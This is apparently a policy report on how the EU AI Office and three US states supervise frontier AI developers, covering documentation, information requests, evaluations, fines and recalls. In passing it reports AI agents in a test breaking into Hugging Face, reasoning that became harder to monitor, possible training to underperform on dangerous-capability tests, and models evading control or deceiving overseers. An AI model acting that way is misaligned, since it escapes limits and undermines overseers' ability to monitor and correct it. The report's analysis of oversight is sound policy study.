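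Other errors would not show up in the documentation. The 200 tasks may differ from what real attackers do, or the testers may have written poor instructions for the model. The company may also have run a harder test and left it out. The Code could allow this, because it requires only results "relevant to understanding" the systemic risks, and the company makes the first judgement about relevance. To find these errors, the Office would have to run its own tests on the model or question the company's staff. No document can establish whether 20 per cent was the right threshold for the dangerous tier.

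### The argument that documentation enables oversight

The AI Office cannot observe every company at work, so it relies heavily on what companies write down. The argument that this allows effective oversight has five premises:

1. The record is accurate.
2. It is complete.
3. It is current.
4. The Office can compare it with other companies' records.
5. The staff who receive it can read and understand it.

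If all five are true, the Office can recognise an unacceptable risk from the record in time to act.

The Code requires signatories to check the quality of their documentation, and the Commission can fine a provider that supplies incorrect information. Fines discourage lies, but a provider can still be mistaken about its own work. For example, before Anthropic discovered the misconfiguration in its cybersecurity tests, it could have honestly described the test environments as isolated when they were not.

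An accurate test score can also be misleading without an explanation of how the tester obtained it. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI, and Multimodal Systems*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out that the same model can get different scores in two common types of test. In one, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In the other, the model writes an answer, and the result depends partly on the settings used to generate the text. The Model Report's explanations of methods and scoring are therefore as important as the scores.

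**Completeness.** Most evidence on this premise comes from published documents. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

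*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that correspond to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. These passages help to show that a measure is practicable, because a company has already adopted or promised it, but they do not show that the company kept its promise. Studies of public documents also cannot show how complete the confidential files are, since a company with a thin system card may have sent the Office a thorough Model Report, or the reverse.

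The rules leave a large gap, because a company that relied on the public benchmarks Prandi and colleagues examined could document its tests perfectly without learning whether its model can evade human oversight.

The required updates keep the record reasonably current for models on sale. The record is weaker before release, because the full Model Report is not due until then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the Office could not count on having a Model Report that covered the model involved. A report on an earlier model may give some warning, since it must describe how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months and cover the model's use in developing and testing other models. But these descriptions can be too general for the Office to foresee a particular accident.

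**Comparability.** Companies' pre-Code safety policies differ in structure as well as wording. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, rely more than most others on numerical benchmarks. The Code gives signatories a common structure, but each defines its own tiers, so one company's second tier for cyberattacks may correspond to another's third.

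Raza and colleagues propose that testers keep each test's original score and also convert it to a band on a common scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). Testers would report results separately for eight dimensions, such as safety and human oversight, so that good performance in one could not hide a failure in another. An agent that took unsafe actions in at least 20 per cent of cases would automatically get the lowest band for safety.

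This would make reports easier to compare, but the bands also involve judgement. An agent that acted unsafely in 19 per cent of cases would avoid the automatic penalty, although few banks would accept that rate in an agent with access to their payments. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to validate the framework in practice. The Commission has a more limited power under Article 53(5) to prescribe methods for measuring computation and energy. Until it does, providers may use their own methods if they describe them.

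The AI Office's safety team has 38 people and deals with perhaps 15 companies at most, so it can realistically read each Model Report closely. The Code also limits what a company has to send without being asked.

Detailed records of AI agents are harder to check. One person reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident at one a minute would need nearly 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks. The Office could use a language model to search for suspicious passages, but that model might miss the same things as the company's own monitoring software. Agents may also write in ways that people find hard to follow. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable.

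None of the five premises is fully true, and the premise of completeness is the weakest. Documentation is most useful for finding contradictions and deciding what to investigate. It is much less reliable as proof that a model is safe, because the company chose most of the tests and may not know what those tests missed.

### The proposal for a public taxonomy

Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers also present choices about values as methods in these documents, and that more technical detail would not reveal those choices. Her first example is the treatment of refusals in the GPT-6 Astra tests. She considers it defensible, but nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

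Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as intended, as the main safeguard. The third is Anthropic's decision not to give the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, the company committed to admitting embedded evaluators.

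She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's development where such choices are unavoidable. It would follow the stages of the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. For each step, providers would record what they decided and on what principle. The Office could then see which companies are outliers and challenge their choices, but it would not prescribe the answer.

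Signatories must already report some of this information. A Model Report must explain how the company scored its evaluations and why it accepts the risks, and the Code's examples of what to report include model reasoning that people can no longer easily follow. The first two decisions should therefore appear in OpenAI's Model Report. The Code has a gap around Anthropic's decision, because it requires a company to explain its choice of external evaluators but not why it denied access to a particular one.

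The main advantage of the taxonomy is that it would make companies' answers easier to compare. If every company had to state how it counted refusals, the Office could compare the answers within an hour. At present it may have to search for them in long reports with different structures. However, companies might write standard answers approved by their lawyers, and the list might miss new kinds of choices. The Office could reduce both problems by asking how each choice affected the result. In the worked example, the company would have to report that its success rate was 6 or 36 per cent depending on the method.

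### Confidentiality and the dispute over publication

Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect the information they obtain. The European Union's *Article 78 Confidentiality* expressly covers intellectual property, trade secrets and source code. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing misconduct to protect the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains that confidentiality should make cooperation "trustful and constructive" and protect public and national security.

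According to a critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Article 78 favours companies by putting secrecy ahead of enforcement. Authorities may disclose information only if this is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define, while companies can often block access just by claiming that something is a trade secret.

Signatories must give the AI Office their Frameworks without redactions. They may redact a Model Report only if national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets. For signatories, the criticism is therefore too strong about the Office's own access. However, the Office may request only those items on the documentation form that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks, so a company could delay by disputing whether the Office needs them.

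The criticism applies more strongly to public disclosure. A signatory may remove sensitive commercial information from its published summaries, as well as details that would weaken its safeguards. It also makes the initial decision about whether a summary is necessary.

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A description of the attacks that defeated a filter could show others how to repeat them, and details of the training could save a competitor months of work. Employees may also describe a model's faults more frankly if they expect only the AI Office to read the report, and lawyers would probably remove the frankest passages from a public version.

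The case for publication is that the Office cannot find and check everything itself. Outsiders noticed OpenAI's agents on DseWiki before the public knew of any report by the company, and independent researchers can check far more calculations than 38 officials. Studies such as that of Stelling and colleagues could not be done without public documents. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model also have an interest in knowing why a company considers the danger acceptable.

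Much of the useful information could be public without helping attackers or competitors. In the worked example, the company could publish its dangerous tier, how it treated refusals and how many there were, but keep the prompts that overcame them secret. It could also list each part it had removed and the reason, so readers would know whether it had withheld a password, a training method or an embarrassing result.

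## The supervisor's powers, from questions to withdrawal from the market

A provider's documents help the AI Office only if it can act when they are missing, contradictory or alarming. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act give it powers ranging from examining complaints to taking a model off the market, and Article 101 adds fines. Article 88 reserves these powers for the Commission.

The hacking example from the discussion of technical documentation shows how the steps connect. A company claims its model completed only 6 per cent of 200 hacking tasks, and the AI Office suspects the true figure is much higher.

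### Complaints and tips

Such a suspicion can arise from ordinary monitoring, which the Office can do without special grounds. Article 89, as published on ai-act-law.eu, lets it take "the necessary actions" to check whether providers comply with the Act and follow codes of practice. For instance, it can compare system cards or buy access to a model like any other customer. The provider does not have to do anything at this stage.

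Downstream providers have a right to complain. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a firm must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach of Articles 53 to 55. The firm cannot complain anonymously. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a supplier may guess who complained if only one customer has had the problem. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, requires the Commission to let the firm comment before closing any formal proceedings that result from its complaint.

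The general public has a separate complaints tool, but it covers only AI systems, and the European Commission expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 from it. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered could use it to complain about the chatbot, but not about the developer's failure to assess the underlying model. The operators of DseWiki, the website OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard, cannot formally complain about the model unless they also build products on it. They can still write to the Office, which may follow up on its own initiative.

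People who work with a provider can use the anonymous whistleblower tool. An engineer at the company in the example could report that her team left a harder hacking test out of the Model Report.

### Qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel's 60 members, most of them academics, serve renewable terms of 24 months. The European Commission limits each country to three members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code; and Maarten Herbosch, who has argued in print that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable. Their knowledge of the rules is useful, but a provider might question the impartiality of an expert who has taken a public position on its case.

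Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the provider. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, issuing an alert requires a simple majority of the members, or at least 31 of the 60.

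After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers once it has informed the AI Board, but it does not have to. Article 90 places no duties on the provider and gives it no right to comment first. Since the Commission can begin most investigations without an alert, an alert mainly puts a warning on record that the Commission would later have to justify ignoring. Gathering 31 votes from experts with other jobs may take too long if an attack is still under way. The panel can also give the Commission reasons to request information from a provider if the panel needs that information for its own tasks.

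### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with a technical compliance dialogue. Because the dialogue is informal, the Office can open one without meeting any legal condition, and a company can decline to take part.

Articles 91 to 93 also provide for a "structured dialogue", which the Office may open before it requests information, access to a model or a measure. The dialogue can end in binding commitments, and an invitation to it restarts the limitation period for fines.

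*Article 91* allows the European Commission to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. In the example, the Office could ask how many of the 200 attempts ended in a refusal and what other hacking tests the company ran.

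The company must answer, but it could object that some of the material is unnecessary for assessing compliance. It can also ask for more time, giving its reasons, before the deadline expires. The company remains responsible for any mistakes even if lawyers answer on its behalf.

### Evaluation with access to the model

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, and it must state its reasons and a deadline when it requests access.

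The procedural regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It also bars the provider from imposing technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Office could therefore repeat the 200 tasks with a version of the model that does not refuse, if the provider's staff can use one.

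The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the testers' activity. Otherwise the provider could see which tasks the Office uses and train the next version of its model to do well on them, or badly if they measure a dangerous ability. But without logs, the provider has no record of its own with which to dispute a faulty test.

Independent experts may carry out the evaluation. Before appointing one, the Commission considers any contracts the expert has had with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. If it did, the Commission would lose many of the most experienced people, because developers hire them as external evaluators. The provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objections clearly prove that the expert does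 not meet the criteria.

### Commitments, measures and withdrawal

Suppose the evaluation shows that the model can complete 36 per cent of the hacking tasks, well above the company's own danger level. In a structured dialogue, the company could offer to install a filter for all customers and reserve the most dangerous functions for vetted security firms. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can make such commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if it supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

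*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to competition law, in which companies can end an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. The Commission gets a safeguard quickly and avoids years in court. But other providers learn less about what the law requires, because nobody decides whether the company infringed it.

If the company offers nothing adequate, the Commission can request measures "where necessary and appropriate". Article 93(1) lists three kinds:

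- (a) measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- (b) measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- (c) restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for dangerous models. If a provider keeps its weights on poorly protected servers, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55 but cannot use point (a) to make the provider improve its security. The Commission would have to either evaluate the model and then rely on point (b), or obtain a commitment from the provider. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help in such an evaluation, since tests of the model's abilities would show little about the servers.

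The measure in point (c) is the harshest, yet it only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because measures must be proportionate. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the Union's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how to challenge the measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. It can act without a prior hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait for one.

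A restriction on a model that runs on the provider's own servers can take effect within hours. Any hospital or bank whose software depends on the model would lose it just as quickly, so the Commission might restrict one dangerous function first. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) advises companies to plan for a switch to another model, citing American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 as an example of how suddenly access can change.

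Withdrawal protects people only from a model's use in the Union. It would not stop a laboratory in California from running a test in which its agents attack a European website. Guarding against that would require better isolation during tests, which the Commission could seek through commitments or under point (b).

### Interim measures

The procedural regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and the evidence suggests an infringement at first sight. The measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply.

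A provider might challenge this power in court. Article 101(6) of the Act authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for fines, and Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, provides for them in its own text. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation merely lets it do so sooner. This argument is reasonable for a model on sale but weaker for an unreleased one, because the Act provides only for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

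### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the percentage gives

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

so the ceiling is €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, it gives

0.03 × €200 million = €6 million,

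and the ceiling of €15 million applies instead. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A fine of €15 million would take 7.5 per cent of the smaller company's turnover, and Article 101 has no reduced ceiling for small firms. However, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and whether the fine is proportionate.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to comply with a requested measure. It can also fine a provider that does not answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

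Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3 per cent or €15 million, for withholding information and for denying access. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99(5), which, according to Mondaq, applies to false information about AI systems given to national authorities and the bodies that certify products. A large model provider that misleads the AI Office therefore risks a fine three times as high as Christoph's figure suggests.

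Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally means a charge for each day of delay, but the only penalty it explicitly allows the Commission to impose is a fine. The Commission may therefore be unable to charge a company for each day it fails to respond, though it could still impose a large fine later.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft rules set a minimum of 14 days. The provider can also see the documents the findings rely on. Since these may contain competitors' secrets, normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance see the unredacted file.

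The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court, so the Commission can negotiate for a long time without losing its power to fine.

### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the Union, gives 24 August 2026, and Mondaq gives 29 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), published on 26 August, cites a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests to companies had already gone out. The first requests therefore cannot date from 29 August, though a further batch might. 29 August was also a Saturday,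 while 24 August was a Monday.

One set of questions covered safety and security. The Office asked how providers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent evaluators test the models, and how providers monitor the models' use after release. The other set covered copyright and the summary of training content. According to Mondaq, it went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

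Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received this second set of requests. Borak, however, gives that figure for both sets combined, and Virkkunen later spoke of around 10 companies for safety and around 20 for copyright. Mondaq has probably applied the total to one of the sets.

The document's title, "Simple request for information", may have misled some recipients. For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, Mondaq explains, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it answers incorrectly. For models, however, Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for not answering.

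The Commission did not initially confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned restriction, withdrawal and recall as possibilities in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

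On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve AI systems. Five days later, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen had said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August safety questions covered the same subjects, so she was probably confirming who had received them rather than announcing a new step. The first requests had gone out more than six weeks before the special meeting, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* presents the requests as a result of the panel's advice.

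A request for information does not open proceedings for a fine, which requires a separate step, although Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and other journalists called this request an investigation. The Office asked more questions in November. By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, proceedings for a fine or a measure against any model provider.

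Some testing has taken place outside this procedure. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. The Commission can learn from such tests, but a company that grants access voluntarily can negotiate the conditions.

### Recalling a model that anyone can download

A recall is hardest to imagine for a model whose weights are public. Suppose a provider publishes a model with systemic risk, and 20,000 people download it within a month. The AI Office then finds that, with a little further training, the model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus.

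The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Applied to a model, this definition would require the provider to try to achieve one of these outcomes, even if it might not succeed, because the definition covers any measure with that aim. The provider could take the files off its website, ask hosting platforms to delete their copies, and warn everyone it knows to be using the model. It could also release a safer version for honest users. But it usually cannot cancel users' permission to use the model, since many open-source licences are irrevocable.

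If 99 per cent of the people in the example delete their files, 200 copies remain, and each can be copied any number of times. A car recall with the same response rate would remove almost all the danger. The people most likely to keep their files include those who want the model for the reason it was recalled. The provider would not break the law by failing to reach them, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence.

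The Commission can address measures under Article 93 only to providers. A platform does not become a provider merely by hosting a copy of the model, nor does a student by keeping the files at home. National authorities can act against companies that still sell products built on the model if those products break the rules for AI systems. This would protect a hospital's patients from a faulty model, but it would not protect a city from someone who uses the model in secret.

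For open models, the Commission's most useful power is therefore to delay or prevent the release, but it may have little time to do so. Under the Code's deadlines, the Office may receive the provider's Framework only a week before the files go online, and the test results in the Model Report only on the day of release. The provider's notification arrives months earlier, and the Office could then request the results in advance.

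The Commission would also need to settle whether it can act at that stage. Its officials hold that the rules cover a model in testing only if it escapes and affects the Union's market. That position would still allow the Commission to deal with an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But if the Commission also applied it to downloadable models, it would give up its only effective chance to intervene.

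### Staff and expertise

Reports of the AI Office's staffing differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit responsible at 36 people at the end of July. The Commission official who spoke to Soares that month counted 38 in AI safety. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that in June Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff. The differences may come from vacancies or from who counts as a member of the unit, and they are too small to affect what the Office can do.

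Pour Demain, an organisation that campaigns for stronger AI supervision, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the 36 to 40 people in the safety unit, which is the relevant comparison because the Office as a whole also promotes innovation and supervises AI systems. Even if the safety unit received all 38 posts that the Commission has proposed, it would have fewer than half the recommended number of people.

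Evaluations would strain the present staff. If the Office tested one model for the Code's four named risks, with four people on each risk for 20 business days, an appropriate length under the Code, it would need 16 people for a month. Two evaluations at once would take 32 of about 38 people away from incident reports, Model Reports and replies to the Office's questions.

Virkkunen said most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Their expertise suits the incidents of 2026 better than it would a case about virology. The Office can appoint outside experts and has recruited a lead scientific adviser for testing, but its own staff must still judge whether an expert's conclusions would withstand a challenge from a company with far more engineers and lawyers.

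### American pressure and the example of the Digital Services Act

A capable supervisor may still hesitate for political reasons. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and large American companies. The Commission as a whole decides on a fine or withdrawal, so the commissioners responsible for trade and foreign policy take part. The risk of American retaliation is therefore likely to affect severe measures more than it affects requests for information.

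The August requests reduced this risk somewhat, because they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Political conditions may also have changed in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the Union now hopes for more support for a global agreement on AI. But President Trump still directs trade policy, so the Commission cannot assume that his objections to European fines no longer matter.

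The Commission has a similar task under the Digital Services Act. The act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, as Christoph points out, and the Commission fined X €120 million only in December 2025. Christoph nevertheless believes the early cases made platforms take the law more seriously.

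The AI Office sent its first formal questions within about three weeks of gaining its powers, which was not a slow start. But after four months it had not announced proceedings against anyone, whereas the first case against X under the platform law had opened after about the same time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team enforcing the platform law was larger and had experience from competition cases. Much of the suspected misconduct by the platforms was also visible to any user, while a model's dangerous abilities or a company's careless tests can remain hidden until an accident.

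### Dialogue or penalties

The Commission has good reasons to begin with dialogue. In conversation, a company may explain a weakness that its lawyers would remove from a formal reply. Harsh treatment might also encourage signatories to leave the Code. The Commission also faces unsettled questions about models in testing and the meaning of a serious incident. If it lost its first case on one of these questions, every provider could rely on the judgment.

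In the open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on European leaders to have the Commission use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported them. The three organisations argue that systemic risk changed greatly during the year, as models gained dangerous hacking abilities and attacked European computer systems. They also claim that strict enforcement would benefit European companies.

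Events in 2025 and 2026 support the letter in one respect. The AI Office had held cooperative talks with providers for almost a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but these talks did not give it enough information to understand what had happened. It afterwards found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. Fines might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI did not intend it and had strong reasons to avoid it.

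The effect of a possible fine depends on how likely a company thinks it is. Suppose a provider with a ceiling of €600 million could save €200 million by leaving out a required safeguard. If it expects a 25 per cent chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is

0.25 × €600 million = €150 million,

and leaving out the safeguard pays. At a probability of 50 per cent, the expected cost is €300 million and the safeguard is cheaper. Doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the ceiling, and the Commission can do it without new legislation. Real companies also care about their reputation, and few would receive the maximum, but a power that nobody expects the Commission to use will do little to change such decisions.

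An early penalty would be easiest to defend where the breach is easy to prove. A company that put a model on the market after August 2025 and has published no summary of its training content has clearly breached a duty. If it also ignores a formal request, the Commission can fine it without arguing that its model poses a systemic risk. Such a case would show that deadlines matter, but it would probably involve a company whose models are not among the most dangerous.

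For OpenAI and Anthropic, an evaluation would be a better next step than an immediate fine. The Office must consult the AI Board first and, if the aim is to check compliance, show that the companies' answers were insufficient. It could then test whether the models still escape from isolation and whether the monitoring that failed in the summer now works. The results would help in both a dialogue and proceedings for a fine, and the Commission needs them before it can require safety measures under Article 93(1)(b).

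## How American state laws supervise the same developers

Three American states regulate many of the same developers as the European Commission, but they rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves. Unlike the Commission, they have no power to test a model or take it off the market. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Comparing these laws with the European rules helps to show which of those rules are necessary for supervision and which were legislative choices.

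### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would belong to the European upper tier but fall outside all three state laws. California wrote the definition first (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording.

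Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained one of the world's most capable models would have to publish a few basic facts about the model and report grave incidents, but it would not face civil penalties for failing to do so, because those apply only to large developers. In Europe, the same company would have to meet every duty in Article 55.

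### What developers publish and file

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which resembles the Safety and Security Framework in the European Code. It describes how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside testers, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models. With each new model, the company publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

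Developers give some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Both they and smaller frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The public cannot obtain these summaries or reports under the states' freedom of information laws.

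The states differ mainly in these respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of an incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
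| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* postpones both the audit and the duty to publish a framework until 1 January 2028.

New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the agency accepts the statement without examining the model. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

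New York's new office may be able to ask developers for more information. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) authorises it to make rules and consider further reporting duties, such as reporting what a developer learned after an incident.

### Catastrophic risk

The three laws protect people from "catastrophic risk", which they define almost identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

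- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

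The European Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than the American definition does. Biased recruitment tools, manipulated elections and Grok's sexualised images are outside the American definition, however many people they affect. So is faulty medical advice that kills hundreds of patients, because the model has not helped with a weapon, escaped control or committed one of the listed crimes. The American definition covers a cyberattack by a model only if it happens without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes an attack in which a model shuts down a power grid under a criminal's close supervision. The European Code would treat this as cyber offence.

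The narrower definition avoids much of the vagueness that Carey criticises in the European term. It is easier to apply after a disaster, since a court can count the deaths and estimate the damage, but a company still has to judge beforehand whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

The American definition is wider in one respect, because it expressly covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release to customers. The Commission and members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models in testing, but a developer in California could not avoid SB 53 by arguing that its model was still being tested.

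The incidents that developers must report form a separate list. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes loss of control, unauthorised access to model weights and theft of the weights, but only if these cause death or bodily injury. Even if nobody is injured, developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply to behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

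### The European and American designs compared

| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Training with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Who sees the documents | The AI Office sees the detailed documents; the public sees the training summary and some other summaries | Everyone sees frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions; only the authorities see incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks |
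| Whether an outsider checks | Signatories use external evaluators to test models, with exceptions | Illinois requires an annual audit of compliance; California and New York require developers to describe their use of outsiders |
| Whether the authority can test or withdraw a model | Yes | These laws give it no such power |
| Which harms count | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Mass casualties or property damage above $1 billion, from three kinds of conduct |

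State legislators considered stricter rules and abandoned many of them. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030 and set its revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, changes meant to answer opponents' concerns removed the audits and raised the threshold.

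New York considered the strictest rules of any state but enacted weaker ones. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they themselves found that it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries. That version also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of those amounts.

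For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the European ceiling is 3 per cent. The state penalty applies to each violation, so several violations would cost more. Even so, a company is unlikely to buy an expensive safeguard just to avoid it. Large developers are likely to worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws.

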